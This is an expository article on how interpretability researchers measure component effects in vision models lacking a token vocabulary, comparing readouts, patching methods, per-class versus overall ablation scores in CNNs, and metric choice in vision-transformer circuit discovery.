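# Effect metrics for vision models that lack a token vocabulary

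## What an effect metric measures, and what replaces the next-token logit

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. Much of it works by intervention, in which a researcher changes one activation inside the network, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the altered part probably matters for the task. A component is any part whose effect is measured this way: a single unit, an attention head, an MLP block (the small feed-forward network inside each layer of a transformer), the activation of one token, or a connection between two of these.

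A network's output is usually a long vector, so "how far the output moves" needs a definition. The readout is the function that turns the model's representation into one score. An effect metric consists of a readout and a rule for comparing and normalising its changes. In language models, the readout nearly always comes from the next-token logits, which score every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. Models that process images have no such vocabulary, so the researcher has to choose a readout, and different readouts can rank the same components differently.

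### The vision transformer

Most of the image models discussed here are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, until then used mainly for language, to images with as few changes as they could. The model cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the Base model), and the model adds a learned vector for the patch's position. The model also adds a vector called the CLS token to the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image, and its state after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image.

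Each layer then does two things. An attention block, with several heads working in parallel (12 per layer in the Base model), moves information between tokens, and an MLP block processes each token by itself. Neither overwrites what it reads:

z′ = z + attention(norm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(norm(z′))

Here z is the set of token vectors entering the layer, and norm is LayerNorm, which centres a vector and rescales it to a standard size. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because each block only adds to this sum, the final CLS vector is the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLP blocks added at the CLS position. A final LayerNorm turns it into the image embedding. A classifier then applies a class head, which is a linear layer with one weight vector per class. The dog logit is the dot product of the embedding with the weight vector for the dog class,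 plus a constant.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs. First, the model processes a clean input, such as the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. Then it processes a corrupted input that calls for a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the model processes the corrupted input again while the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. For an image model, the two inputs might be a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a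 cat.

The choice of input pair limits what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with sentences about landmarks. Patching between a sentence about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre locates where the model processes the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates where it represents the language. Two photographs of different animals usually also differ in pose, background and light, so a patch between them tends to trace a mixture of these differences.

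The result also depends on the direction of patching. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. When an output needs both of two components, restoring one does not restore the behaviour, but damaging either breaks it. When either component is enough by itself, damaging one has no effect on the output.

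Ablation needs no second input. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which keeps what is common to all images and removes only what is specific to the current one. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

A full sweep by patching costs one run of the model per component. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching avoids the sweep with a linear estimate, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced for this purpose. If M is the metric, a the activation in the run under study and a′ the value to patch in, then

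effect ≈ (a′ − a) · gradient of M at a

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every component at once. Nanda says this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for all heads at all positions of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He also reports that the estimate is decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream.

Attribution patching fails in known ways. Kramár and colleagues found that it gave some important components estimates near zero, either because an attention weight was on a flat part of its curve, where the gradient vanishes, or because a positive and a negative effect nearly cancelled. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network downstream of the patch. They add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which requires one more backward pass. The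 curvature in that term differed from the curvature at the component itself by factors of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. For the robot-control model *π*0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.089 between attribution patching and real patching, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This also applies to the readout, because M includes it. A nonlinear readout, such as a probability, adds curvature and therefore error. The method fails completely if the readout is flat at the starting point, as it is when a score compares an embedding with itself.

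### Direct and total effects

Patching and ablation measure a component's total effect on the output, including its influence through later components. The direct effect is only what the component itself adds to the final representation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines both effects by setting the component to a new value. Everything downstream then responds when measuring the total effect, while every other component keeps its original value when measuring the direct effect. Because the residual stream is additive, the direct effect can be computed without a second run. It is the dot product of the component's output with the direction of the answer, once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed.

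In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though an ablation removes the direct contribution and also disturbs later layers. Later layers compensated, and in the middle of the network they restored about 70% of the lost logit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured the same thing for single attention heads. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the right answer and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Early layers have a large total effect and almost no direct one, because they act through what later layers build on them. Ranking components by direct effect therefore measures something different from ranking them by ablation, even with the same readout.

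### The normalised logit difference

The usual metric in language-model work takes the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. With LD for this logit difference, the score of a patch is

normalised effect = (LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the patch has recovered 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) describes both logit-difference recovery and its normalisation as common practice. The formula does not require words. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to a transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves (a quantity from number theory), averages over 200 pairs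 of curves, and finds that in the second layer the effect is almost entirely at the CLS position.

One reason to prefer the logit difference to other metrics is its scale. Components add vectors to the residual stream, and the logit difference is nearly a linear function of that stream, so a component that writes the same vector gets about the same score whatever the others do. Probability is exponential in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse for exploration because it doesn't change until some component changes the answer, and that component then gets all the credit. Log probability behaves better, but flattens once the right answer already ranks first.

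Probability also cannot fall below zero, so it can miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda show this on a standard task in which the small language model GPT-2 has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Two attention heads are known to work against the right answer. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which did not pass the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. Logit difference detected both heads. When they swapped in three unrelated names, the probability fell to 0.0005, and neither head could be detected using probability.

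Subtracting the "John" logit from the "Mary" logit also removes effects that don't bear on the choice between the two names, such as that of a head that raises every name equally. KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one, doesn't remove these effects. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits, and it has the advantage of penalising any departure from the clean output, so a circuit can't score better by leaving out harmful components. However, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, it is also sensitive to variation unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

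Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of metric matters for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where earlier work by Meng and colleagues had placed the retrieval of a fact at the last token of its subject. They patched MLP outputs at all token positions, five adjacent layers at a time, and divided the summed effect at the last subject token by the summed effect at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping the subject for another, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference, using the same model, prompts and patches. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with logit difference, so the metrics disagreed about whether the last token had the larger effect. The result dates from 2023, when the model was already old, and no ground truth exists to show which ratio is right. Still, it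 shows that a claim about where a model stores something can depend heavily on the metric.

Logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit goes up or because the wrong one's goes down. The corrupted run starts out favouring the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. The normalised score also has no upper limit. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in a leading interpretability benchmark's score for faithfulness, meaning how well a selected part of the model, run alone, preserves the behaviour of the whole. Values far above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset poor values at others, so they also report how often the right answer still beats the wrong one.

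### What an image model lacks

Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the expected change in a metric, and remark that their formalism carries over easily to models other than language models. This is true of everything except the metric, since their examples all depend on next tokens: next-token loss, the log-probability difference between two next tokens, and the probability of the correct next token.

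In a language model the last matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. That matrix gives a researcher three things at no cost: a direction in the final representation for each possible answer, a name for each direction, and the assurance that the model itself uses these directions to produce its output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, a paper on a software toolkit for vision models, observe that image patches come from no fixed dictionary and that vision models mostly learn by contrastive or unsupervised training instead of next-token prediction. Such a model delivers an embedding of several hundred numbers, with no list of what they stand for. Six substitutes are in use:

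- Class head: the logit of one class, or the difference between two, from the last linear layer of a classifier.
- Text direction: the match between the image embedding and the embedding of a text prompt, in a model such as CLIP that learned to pair images with captions.
- Probe: the output of a small classifier or regressor that the researcher trains on the frozen model's activations.
- Class prototype: similarity to the mean embedding of a set of images of one class.
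- Embedding similarity: closeness of the altered embedding to the original.
- Pretraining loss: the change in the quantity that the model minimised during training.

The class head is the closest equivalent to a language model's vocabulary matrix. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it to the CLS token at intermediate layers, as a language-model study would apply the vocabulary matrix. The head provides named directions that the model uses, but only for the classes in its training set, and a model without supervised training has no such head. Text prompts, linear probes and prototypes offer a much wider choice of directions, but the model may not use the one chosen. Embedding similarity compares embeddings with each other, so it needs no direction. A score like this, which uses no class, text or probe, is a label-free metric. It reflects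 every change in the embedding but does not show what the change represents.

### One embedding, four metrics

A small example makes the differences concrete. Suppose that three components write the whole of a final embedding of length three, and that no later component responds when one of them disappears, so that direct and total effects coincide:

A = (2, 0, 0), B = (1, 4, 0), C = (0, 0, 6)

Their sum is (3, 4, 6). The class head has weight vectors (1, 1, 0) for dog and (−1, 1, 0) for cat, and we leave out the final LayerNorm for now. The dog logit is 3 + 4 = 7, the cat logit is −3 + 4 = 1, and the difference is 6. The table shows the effect of zero-ablating each component.

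| Component removed | Embedding left | Change in dog logit | Change in dog minus cat | Distance the embedding moves | Change in cosine to dog direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 4, 6) | −2 | −4 | 2 | −0.148 |
| B | (2, 0, 6) | −5 | −2 | 4.12 | −0.410 |
| C | (3, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | +0.356 |

B matters most by the dog logit, A by the difference between the dog and cat logits, and C by distance. All three columns are correct. B writes mostly to the second coordinate, which counts equally towards dog and cat, as evidence of fur and four legs would. That evidence explains why the dog logit is high but hardly explains why the answer is dog rather than cat, which depends only on the first coordinate. C writes something that neither class vector reads. This might be the background of the photograph, so C could be the component of interest in a study of how the model represents scenes.

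The answer also depends on the alternative class. Add a third class, car, with the weight vector (0, 0, 1). Its logit is 6, so dog leads it by only 1. Removing A lowers this lead by 2, removing B lowers it by 5, and removing C raises it by 6. C had no effect on dog's lead over cat, but it has the largest effect on dog's lead over car, which it reduces. A language-model researcher with a prompt about John and Mary has an obvious wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted. An image classifier with a thousand classes has 999 alternatives for each image, and it is often unclear which one is the natural contrast.

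Probability and accuracy behave here as expected from the language-model work. With dog and cat as the only classes, the probability of dog starts at 0.998. Removing A lowers it by 0.117 and removing B lowers it by 0.016, so A's effect is more than seven times B's in probability, compared with twice B's in logit difference. Accuracy does not change for any of the three, because dog still scores higher than cat each time.

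The numbers in the example were chosen to make the metrics disagree, and components in real models may not differ so clearly. *Weight Patching* (2026), a language-model study, compares KL divergence over the vocabulary with similarity to an internal anchor vector and finds nearly the same heads and neurons at the top of both rankings. This gives some support to metrics that use internal vectors, but not to every embedding score, because similarity to one chosen anchor is more like a class direction than like the raw distance moved.

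### How dividing by the norm changes a score

The last column of the table uses cosine similarity, the common score for models that compare embeddings. The cosine to the dog direction is the dog logit divided by the product of the lengths of the embedding and the dog vector. For the intact embedding, that gives 7 / (7.81 × 1.414) = 0.634. Removing A or B lowers the cosine. Removing C raises it to 0.990, even though C writes nothing along the dog direction and the dog logit stays at 7.

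Removing C raises the cosine score for dog because cosine similarity divides by the embedding's length. With C, that length is 7.81 instead of 5, so the same dog evidence makes up a smaller share of the embedding. A reader who knew only the cosine scores might conclude that C suppresses dogs.

Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for the same effect in the final LayerNorm of language models, and it fits the cosine exactly. Let S be the length of the embedding before the ablation and S′ its length afterwards. Then

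change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The direct effect is the component's own share of the score at the original length. For C that share is zero and S/S′ is 1.562, so the whole change comes from the first term, 0.562 × 0.634 = 0.356. For B the first term is +0.149 and the second is −0.559, for a total of −0.410. Even when the sign is right, the shorter vector offsets part of the loss. At constant length, removing B would lower the score by 0.453 and removing A would lower it by 0.181.

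The effect also occurs in trained models. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the final layer of the language model Pythia-160M, where only the LayerNorm could compensate for an ablation. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. For another head in that model, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scaling factor shrank in every case under zero ablation and in 98.75% of cases under mean ablation. Vision transformers also have a final LayerNorm, which can distort their class logits in the same way. Apart from constant terms, rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can widen or narrow the gap between the dog and cat logits but cannot reverse their order.

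McGrath and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the normalisation factor at its value in the intact run, which makes the contributions additive again. In the example, the cosine effects become −0.181, −0.453 and 0, which are the dog-logit effects divided by a constant. This is the right way to measure a direct effect, but it does not measure how the model's output would change without the component, because a model that scores by cosine would rate the shorter embedding as a better match for dog. The type of ablation can matter just as much. If C writes (0, 0, 6) on every image, mean ablation puts the same vector back, so the cosine stays at 0.634 and the apparent suppression of dogs disappears.

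## Ablating units in convolutional networks: overall accuracy against per-class accuracy

Before vision transformers, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly the filter responded at every position. In this literature, a "unit" usually means one whole feature map. Some units respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as cats or beds, and in 2018 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether those units matter. Both groups removed single units and measured the damage, but they scored it differently, which caused much of the disagreement.

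### Selectivity and overall loss

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, were mainly interested in memorisation. They trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as more and more units were removed. They then asked whether the units that matter most are the ones that respond to a single class. Their measure of this was

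selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean activity on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for one class only scores 1. A unit with a mean activity of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

They ablated a unit by holding it at zero for every image. Mean ablation, which holds the unit at its average activation instead, did more damage in their tests, perhaps because many feature maps are at zero most of the time, so a constant average is a more unusual input for later layers. They measured the effect as the change in test loss, which averages over all test images and therefore over all classes. For their largest network, they used top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's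 five highest-ranked answers.

Selectivity predicted this score poorly. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

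Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that methods that explain a network through such units may be misleading. They added that they had tested only selectivity for classes, and that other features might behave differently. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for a general audience, that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

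### The same ablation, class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment on two convolutional classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18. They trained each on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. They silenced a unit by setting its weights and bias to zero, and measured the drop in accuracy overall and for each class. They used the largest per-class drop to summarize the unit's class results in one number.

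One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. No single unit in that layer lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point when removed, but more than half of them lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

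Ablating more selective units also did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. A simple classifier given only a unit's selectivity for each class correctly identified which of the 365 classes was hit worst for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on.

Zhou and colleagues computed both scores from the same ablations of the same networks, so only the metric can explain that reversal. The size of the class effects, however, depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made the largest drops in class accuracy smaller, and dropout, which turns off random units during training, made them much smaller. Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks generally had batch normalisation, while the AlexNet with the bed unit did not. Some of the difference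 between the two papers' results may therefore come from the networks.

### What averaging does to a class-specific effect

If all K classes are equally frequent, overall accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies, so

change in overall accuracy = (sum of the changes in class accuracy) / K

If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 classes by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by 50/1,000 = 0.05 points. On ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, that is 25 of 50,000 images. Even if accuracy on that class fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points. The table compares this unit (A) with two others.

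| Unit | Effect of removing it | Change in overall accuracy | Change for the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One class loses 50 points | −0.05 | −50 |
| B | Every class loses 1 point | −1 | −1 |
| C | One class loses 50 points, the other 999 gain 0.06 each | +0.01 | −50 |

B is twenty times as important as A when measured by overall accuracy, but A is fifty times as important as B when measured by the worst-hit class. The bed unit lies somewhere between them. Its two worst-hit classes lost a combined 38 points. Averaged over 365 classes, that is 0.10 points of overall accuracy, about half of the drop that Zhou and colleagues measured.

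Unit C looks harmful because overall accuracy improves without it. Real networks contain units like this. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, deleted units one at a time from late layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, another convolutional classifier. In one AlexNet layer of 4,096 units, 597 were more selective than the median and lowered the overall loss when deleted. Deleting one of these units typically raised the loss on the unit's own category and lowered it on the others. This fits the suggestion that selective units may be harmful, since some of them are harmful on average, although the network still depends on them for the class they respond to.

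However, averaging cannot explain everything that Morcos and colleagues found. Their strongest result came from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so a 50-point loss on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points. If each selective unit in that network had been vital to one class, ablating them should have noticeably lowered overall accuracy in at least some cases. More likely, many of them were not vital to any class, either because other units carried the same information or because later layers made little use of them.

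### What survives of each paper

Zhou and colleagues reproduced the central result of Morcos and colleagues, that selectivity does not identify the units on which average performance depends. The finding of Morcos and colleagues about memorising networks also holds, because it concerns how a whole network degrades, and per-class scores have no bearing on that. But these results do not show that selective units are unimportant to the network, or that studying them is misleading. Showing that would require a metric that can detect a unit's importance to a single class, which overall accuracy across 1,000 classes can hardly do.

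Zhou and colleagues' main claim, that single units can matter a great deal to particular classes, is also well supported, but their claim that selectivity predicts which units do so is weaker. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review by two of the original authors and a neuroscientist, accepted that some highly selective units are critical for individual classes. However, they called the correlation between selectivity and the largest drop in class accuracy relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22. On the usual reading, selectivity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that drop between units. Many selective units were unimportant by this measure too. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, also point out that the class a unit prefers is not always the class that loses accuracy.

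A unit's response and its effect are therefore separate, even under a suitable metric. In a recent example, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identifies 36 neurons in an image-reconstruction model that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise. Restoring those neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

### Redundancy and groups of units

If units duplicate one another, removing them one at a time makes each look unimportant, whichever readout is used. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the 2018 result for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when many units are removed together.

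Instead of ablating units, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that penalises selectivity in every unit, then measured how well the resulting networks classified. With the penalty, a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet gained over 2 points of test accuracy. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy with 2.5 times less selectivity, and lost only about 2 points when selectivity was close to zero. Overall accuracy is a reasonable score here because the penalty acts on all units at once, so widespread damage would lower the average. The result shows that a network can learn to classify without selective units. It does not show whether an ordinary network relies on the selective units it has, and ablation is still the more direct test of that.

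Other researchers also used ablation but removed units in groups. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places. For each scene class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all the others, a two-way test in which guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

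| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

In the last two rows, removing 20 units leaves the network almost unable to detect ski resorts but barely affects its overall accuracy, and removing the other 492 has nearly the opposite effect. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0% on average. Earlier greedy ablation by Zhou and colleagues gave a similar result. Removing ten well-chosen units lowered a class's accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units barely changed it.

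Overall accuracy is sensitive to some ablations. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, scored the 17,216 filters of the classifier Inception-v3 with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages the change in a chosen metric when a filter joins subsets of the other filters, so it accounts for redundancy. With overall accuracy as the metric, removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered it from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Many of the critical filters were extreme versions of unit B, in early layers where they respond to features that every class needs, such as colour and texture.

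When Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a single class as the metric instead, they found different filters, mostly in deeper layers. For example, removing 40 of these ruined the network's recognition of zebras but left overall accuracy intact. This contrast is partly a result of how they chose the filters, since they had first excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. Shapley values add up across metrics, so if classes are equally frequent, a filter's overall value is the mean of its values for the separate classes. Ghorbani and Zou also scored filters by how much they help an attacker fool the network, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.3 with the ranking by accuracy.

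A group of units can also matter for overall accuracy without being specialised. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, divided networks into clusters of strongly connected units and silenced one cluster at a time. They measured the drop in overall accuracy and the range of drops across classes, and compared both with the results for random groups of the same size in the same layer. On their scale, 1 means no difference from random groups. Clusters in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet scored 1.205 for the overall drop and 0.790 for the range, so they were more important than random groups but less tied to particular classes.

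More recent work tends to report accuracy on the target class alongside accuracy on the other classes. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, grouped the channels of a ResNet-50 by their joint contribution to the top logit. Removing the 2% of channels most associated with the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. The same choice between measuring one class and measuring the whole output arises for class-specific circuits in vision transformers.

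### A wrong metric and a different question

In 2018, overall accuracy was a suitable metric for shrinking a network while keeping its average performance, and removing the bed unit lowers it only slightly. The mistake was to also use it to judge how the network recognises a particular class, such as youth hostel, which requires measuring accuracy on that class.

The largest class drop, however, can make a unit look specialised when it is not, because it is the worst of many noisy results. Suppose that removing a unit has no class-specific effect, and only turns a random 2% of all images from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, at least one class will lose 10 points or more about three times out of four.

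The class drops in the main examples from Zhou and colleagues are far larger than chance would produce in this way. Their Places set had 200 images per class, so the youth hostel drop amounts to 46 images and the waterfall drop to 100. They also ablated random directions by rotating the layer's activations, setting one coordinate to zero and rotating back. Chance is as likely to produce a large class drop for a random direction as for a real unit, but the largest drops for random directions were smaller than those for real units.

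A more general safeguard is to choose the classes on one set of images and measure the drop in accuracy on another. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* does this for groups of units that respond to faces, bodies, scenes or words. ImageNet has no face class, so nobody could say in advance which classes to check. Silencing the face units reduced accuracy most for several dog breeds and for objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles.

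## Class circuits in a vision transformer: logit difference against KL divergence

Removing a whole unit cuts every path through it, so it cannot show which later components relied on that unit. Language-model researchers therefore often remove single connections to find a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces some behaviour without the rest of the model. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, brought this approach to vision transformers with a method called Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). They searched for class-specific circuits in a ViT-B with a class head for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and in OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP, which scores an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of text prompts.

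### The graph and the corrupted images

Vi-CD treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input embedding and the final logits. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to a node is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge. A researcher can cut the edge from one head to one later MLP block and leave the head's other edges intact.

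A ViT-B has 12 layers of 12 heads, which would give 11,611 edges if every head received its input separately. Żukowska and colleagues merge the inputs of all the heads in a layer into one node, which reduces the count to 2,041. As a result, a circuit can show that a signal reaches the attention block of layer 7, but not which heads use it.

The clean inputs for each class are 128 ImageNet images that the model classified correctly. The corrupted versions come from ForAug, a dataset made by cutting out the main object and filling the hole with plausible background using an inpainting model, so a zebra on grassland becomes empty grassland. The paired images share their background, unlike photographs of two different animals. An edge that carries only background information therefore has nearly the same value in both runs, so replacing it has little effect and the search concentrates on the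 object.

However, the edges outside the circuit still carry information about the grassland. If the model recognises zebras partly by their surroundings, it can use that information even though those edges don't count towards the circuit's size.

### The rule for removing an edge

Vi-CD adapts ACDC, an algorithm for language models that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced. ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the edge's clean value with its value from the corrupted run. It removes the edge for good if

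KL(full model, circuit without the edge) − KL(full model, circuit so far) < τ

where KL is the KL divergence between the two output distributions, averaged over the inputs, and τ is a threshold. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

Each test runs on the model as pruned so far. If two edges carry the same information, removing the first has little effect, so that edge is pruned. The second is then indispensable and stays, so which edge remains depends on the order of the tests.

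Vi-CD keeps this procedure but replaces KL divergence with what Żukowska and colleagues call the target logit difference. (One line of their appendix reverses the rule and keeps the edges below the threshold. This must be a slip, because it would keep the least important edges.)

### Two readings of "target logit difference"

Żukowska and colleagues give no formula for this score. It could be the usual difference between the logits of two answers, or the change in the target class's logit when an edge is removed.

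"Logit difference" here probably means the change in the target class's own logit, though the paper does not settle this. The class-circuit task sets the target against all other classes and never names a rival. The paper gives the metric for its gradient-based baselines as "the target logit". It also describes edges as having a target logit difference, which makes most sense as the change caused by removing the edge. However, the name suggests a contrast between two classes, as does the paper's remark that the score is aligned with the model's decision boundary, since a boundary lies between classes.

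Logit difference and KL divergence give high scores to different edges. Suppose three edges help a model recognise a Pembroke corgi, and the closest competing class is the Cardigan corgi.

| What the edge carries | Adds to Pembroke logit | Adds to Cardigan logit | Loss in Pembroke logit if removed | Loss in Pembroke minus Cardigan if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-legged dog | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
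| Short tail | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pointed ears | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Pruning by the target's own logit keeps the short-legged-dog edge and discards the pointed-ears edge, although the Cardigan logit may overtake the target's without the pointed-ears edge. Pruning by the difference between the two logits keeps the pointed-ears edge and discards the short-legged-dog edge.

This affects one of the paper's main findings. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shared many more edges with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench, while the revolver circuit overlapped most with those for rifles. If Vi-CD selects edges by the target's own logit, edges that carry evidence for "dog" enter the circuit of every breed, so this overlap is expected and does not show that the model uses the same connections to tell the breeds apart. If Vi-CD had contrasted the target with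 the nearest breed, the shared evidence would have cancelled and the overlap would be more surprising.

The paper also leaves open whether the rule counts changes in both directions or only losses. If only losses count, the rule always removes edges that lower the target logit, and the circuit can score higher than the full model. Conmy and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 when the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The full model had a logit difference of 4.11, but some circuits selected by logit difference exceeded 15. Circuits selected this way did not include the heads that work against the correct answer at any threshold. Circuits selected by KL divergence did include them, but only at a very low threshold and alongside many heads from outside the known circuit.

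### Does a classifier have a distribution to compare?

Conmy and colleagues preferred KL divergence partly because a circuit cannot improve its score by overshooting the full model. Żukowska and colleagues argue that this metric suits vision less well because most vision classifiers have no fixed token dictionary, so comparing whole distributions is less directly aligned with classification.

The lack of a token vocabulary does not rule out KL divergence for either of their models. The ViT-B has a fixed list of 1,000 classes, and for OpenCLIP they used a fixed matrix of text embeddings for the same classes. A softmax turns either set of logits into a probability distribution, and they computed KL divergence for both models. The objection would apply to a self-supervised model with no class list.

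The argument about alignment with the task is stronger. Suppose the full model gives probabilities of 0.90 to Pembroke corgi, 0.08 to Cardigan corgi and 0.02 to a third class. One circuit gives 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, and its KL divergence from the full model is 0.083. Another gives 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, for a divergence of 0.085. The two divergences are almost equal, although the first circuit reorders the losing classes and the second gives the right answer a higher probability. Someone who wants a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour should care about both changes, but neither may matter for finding which edges identify Pembroke corgis.

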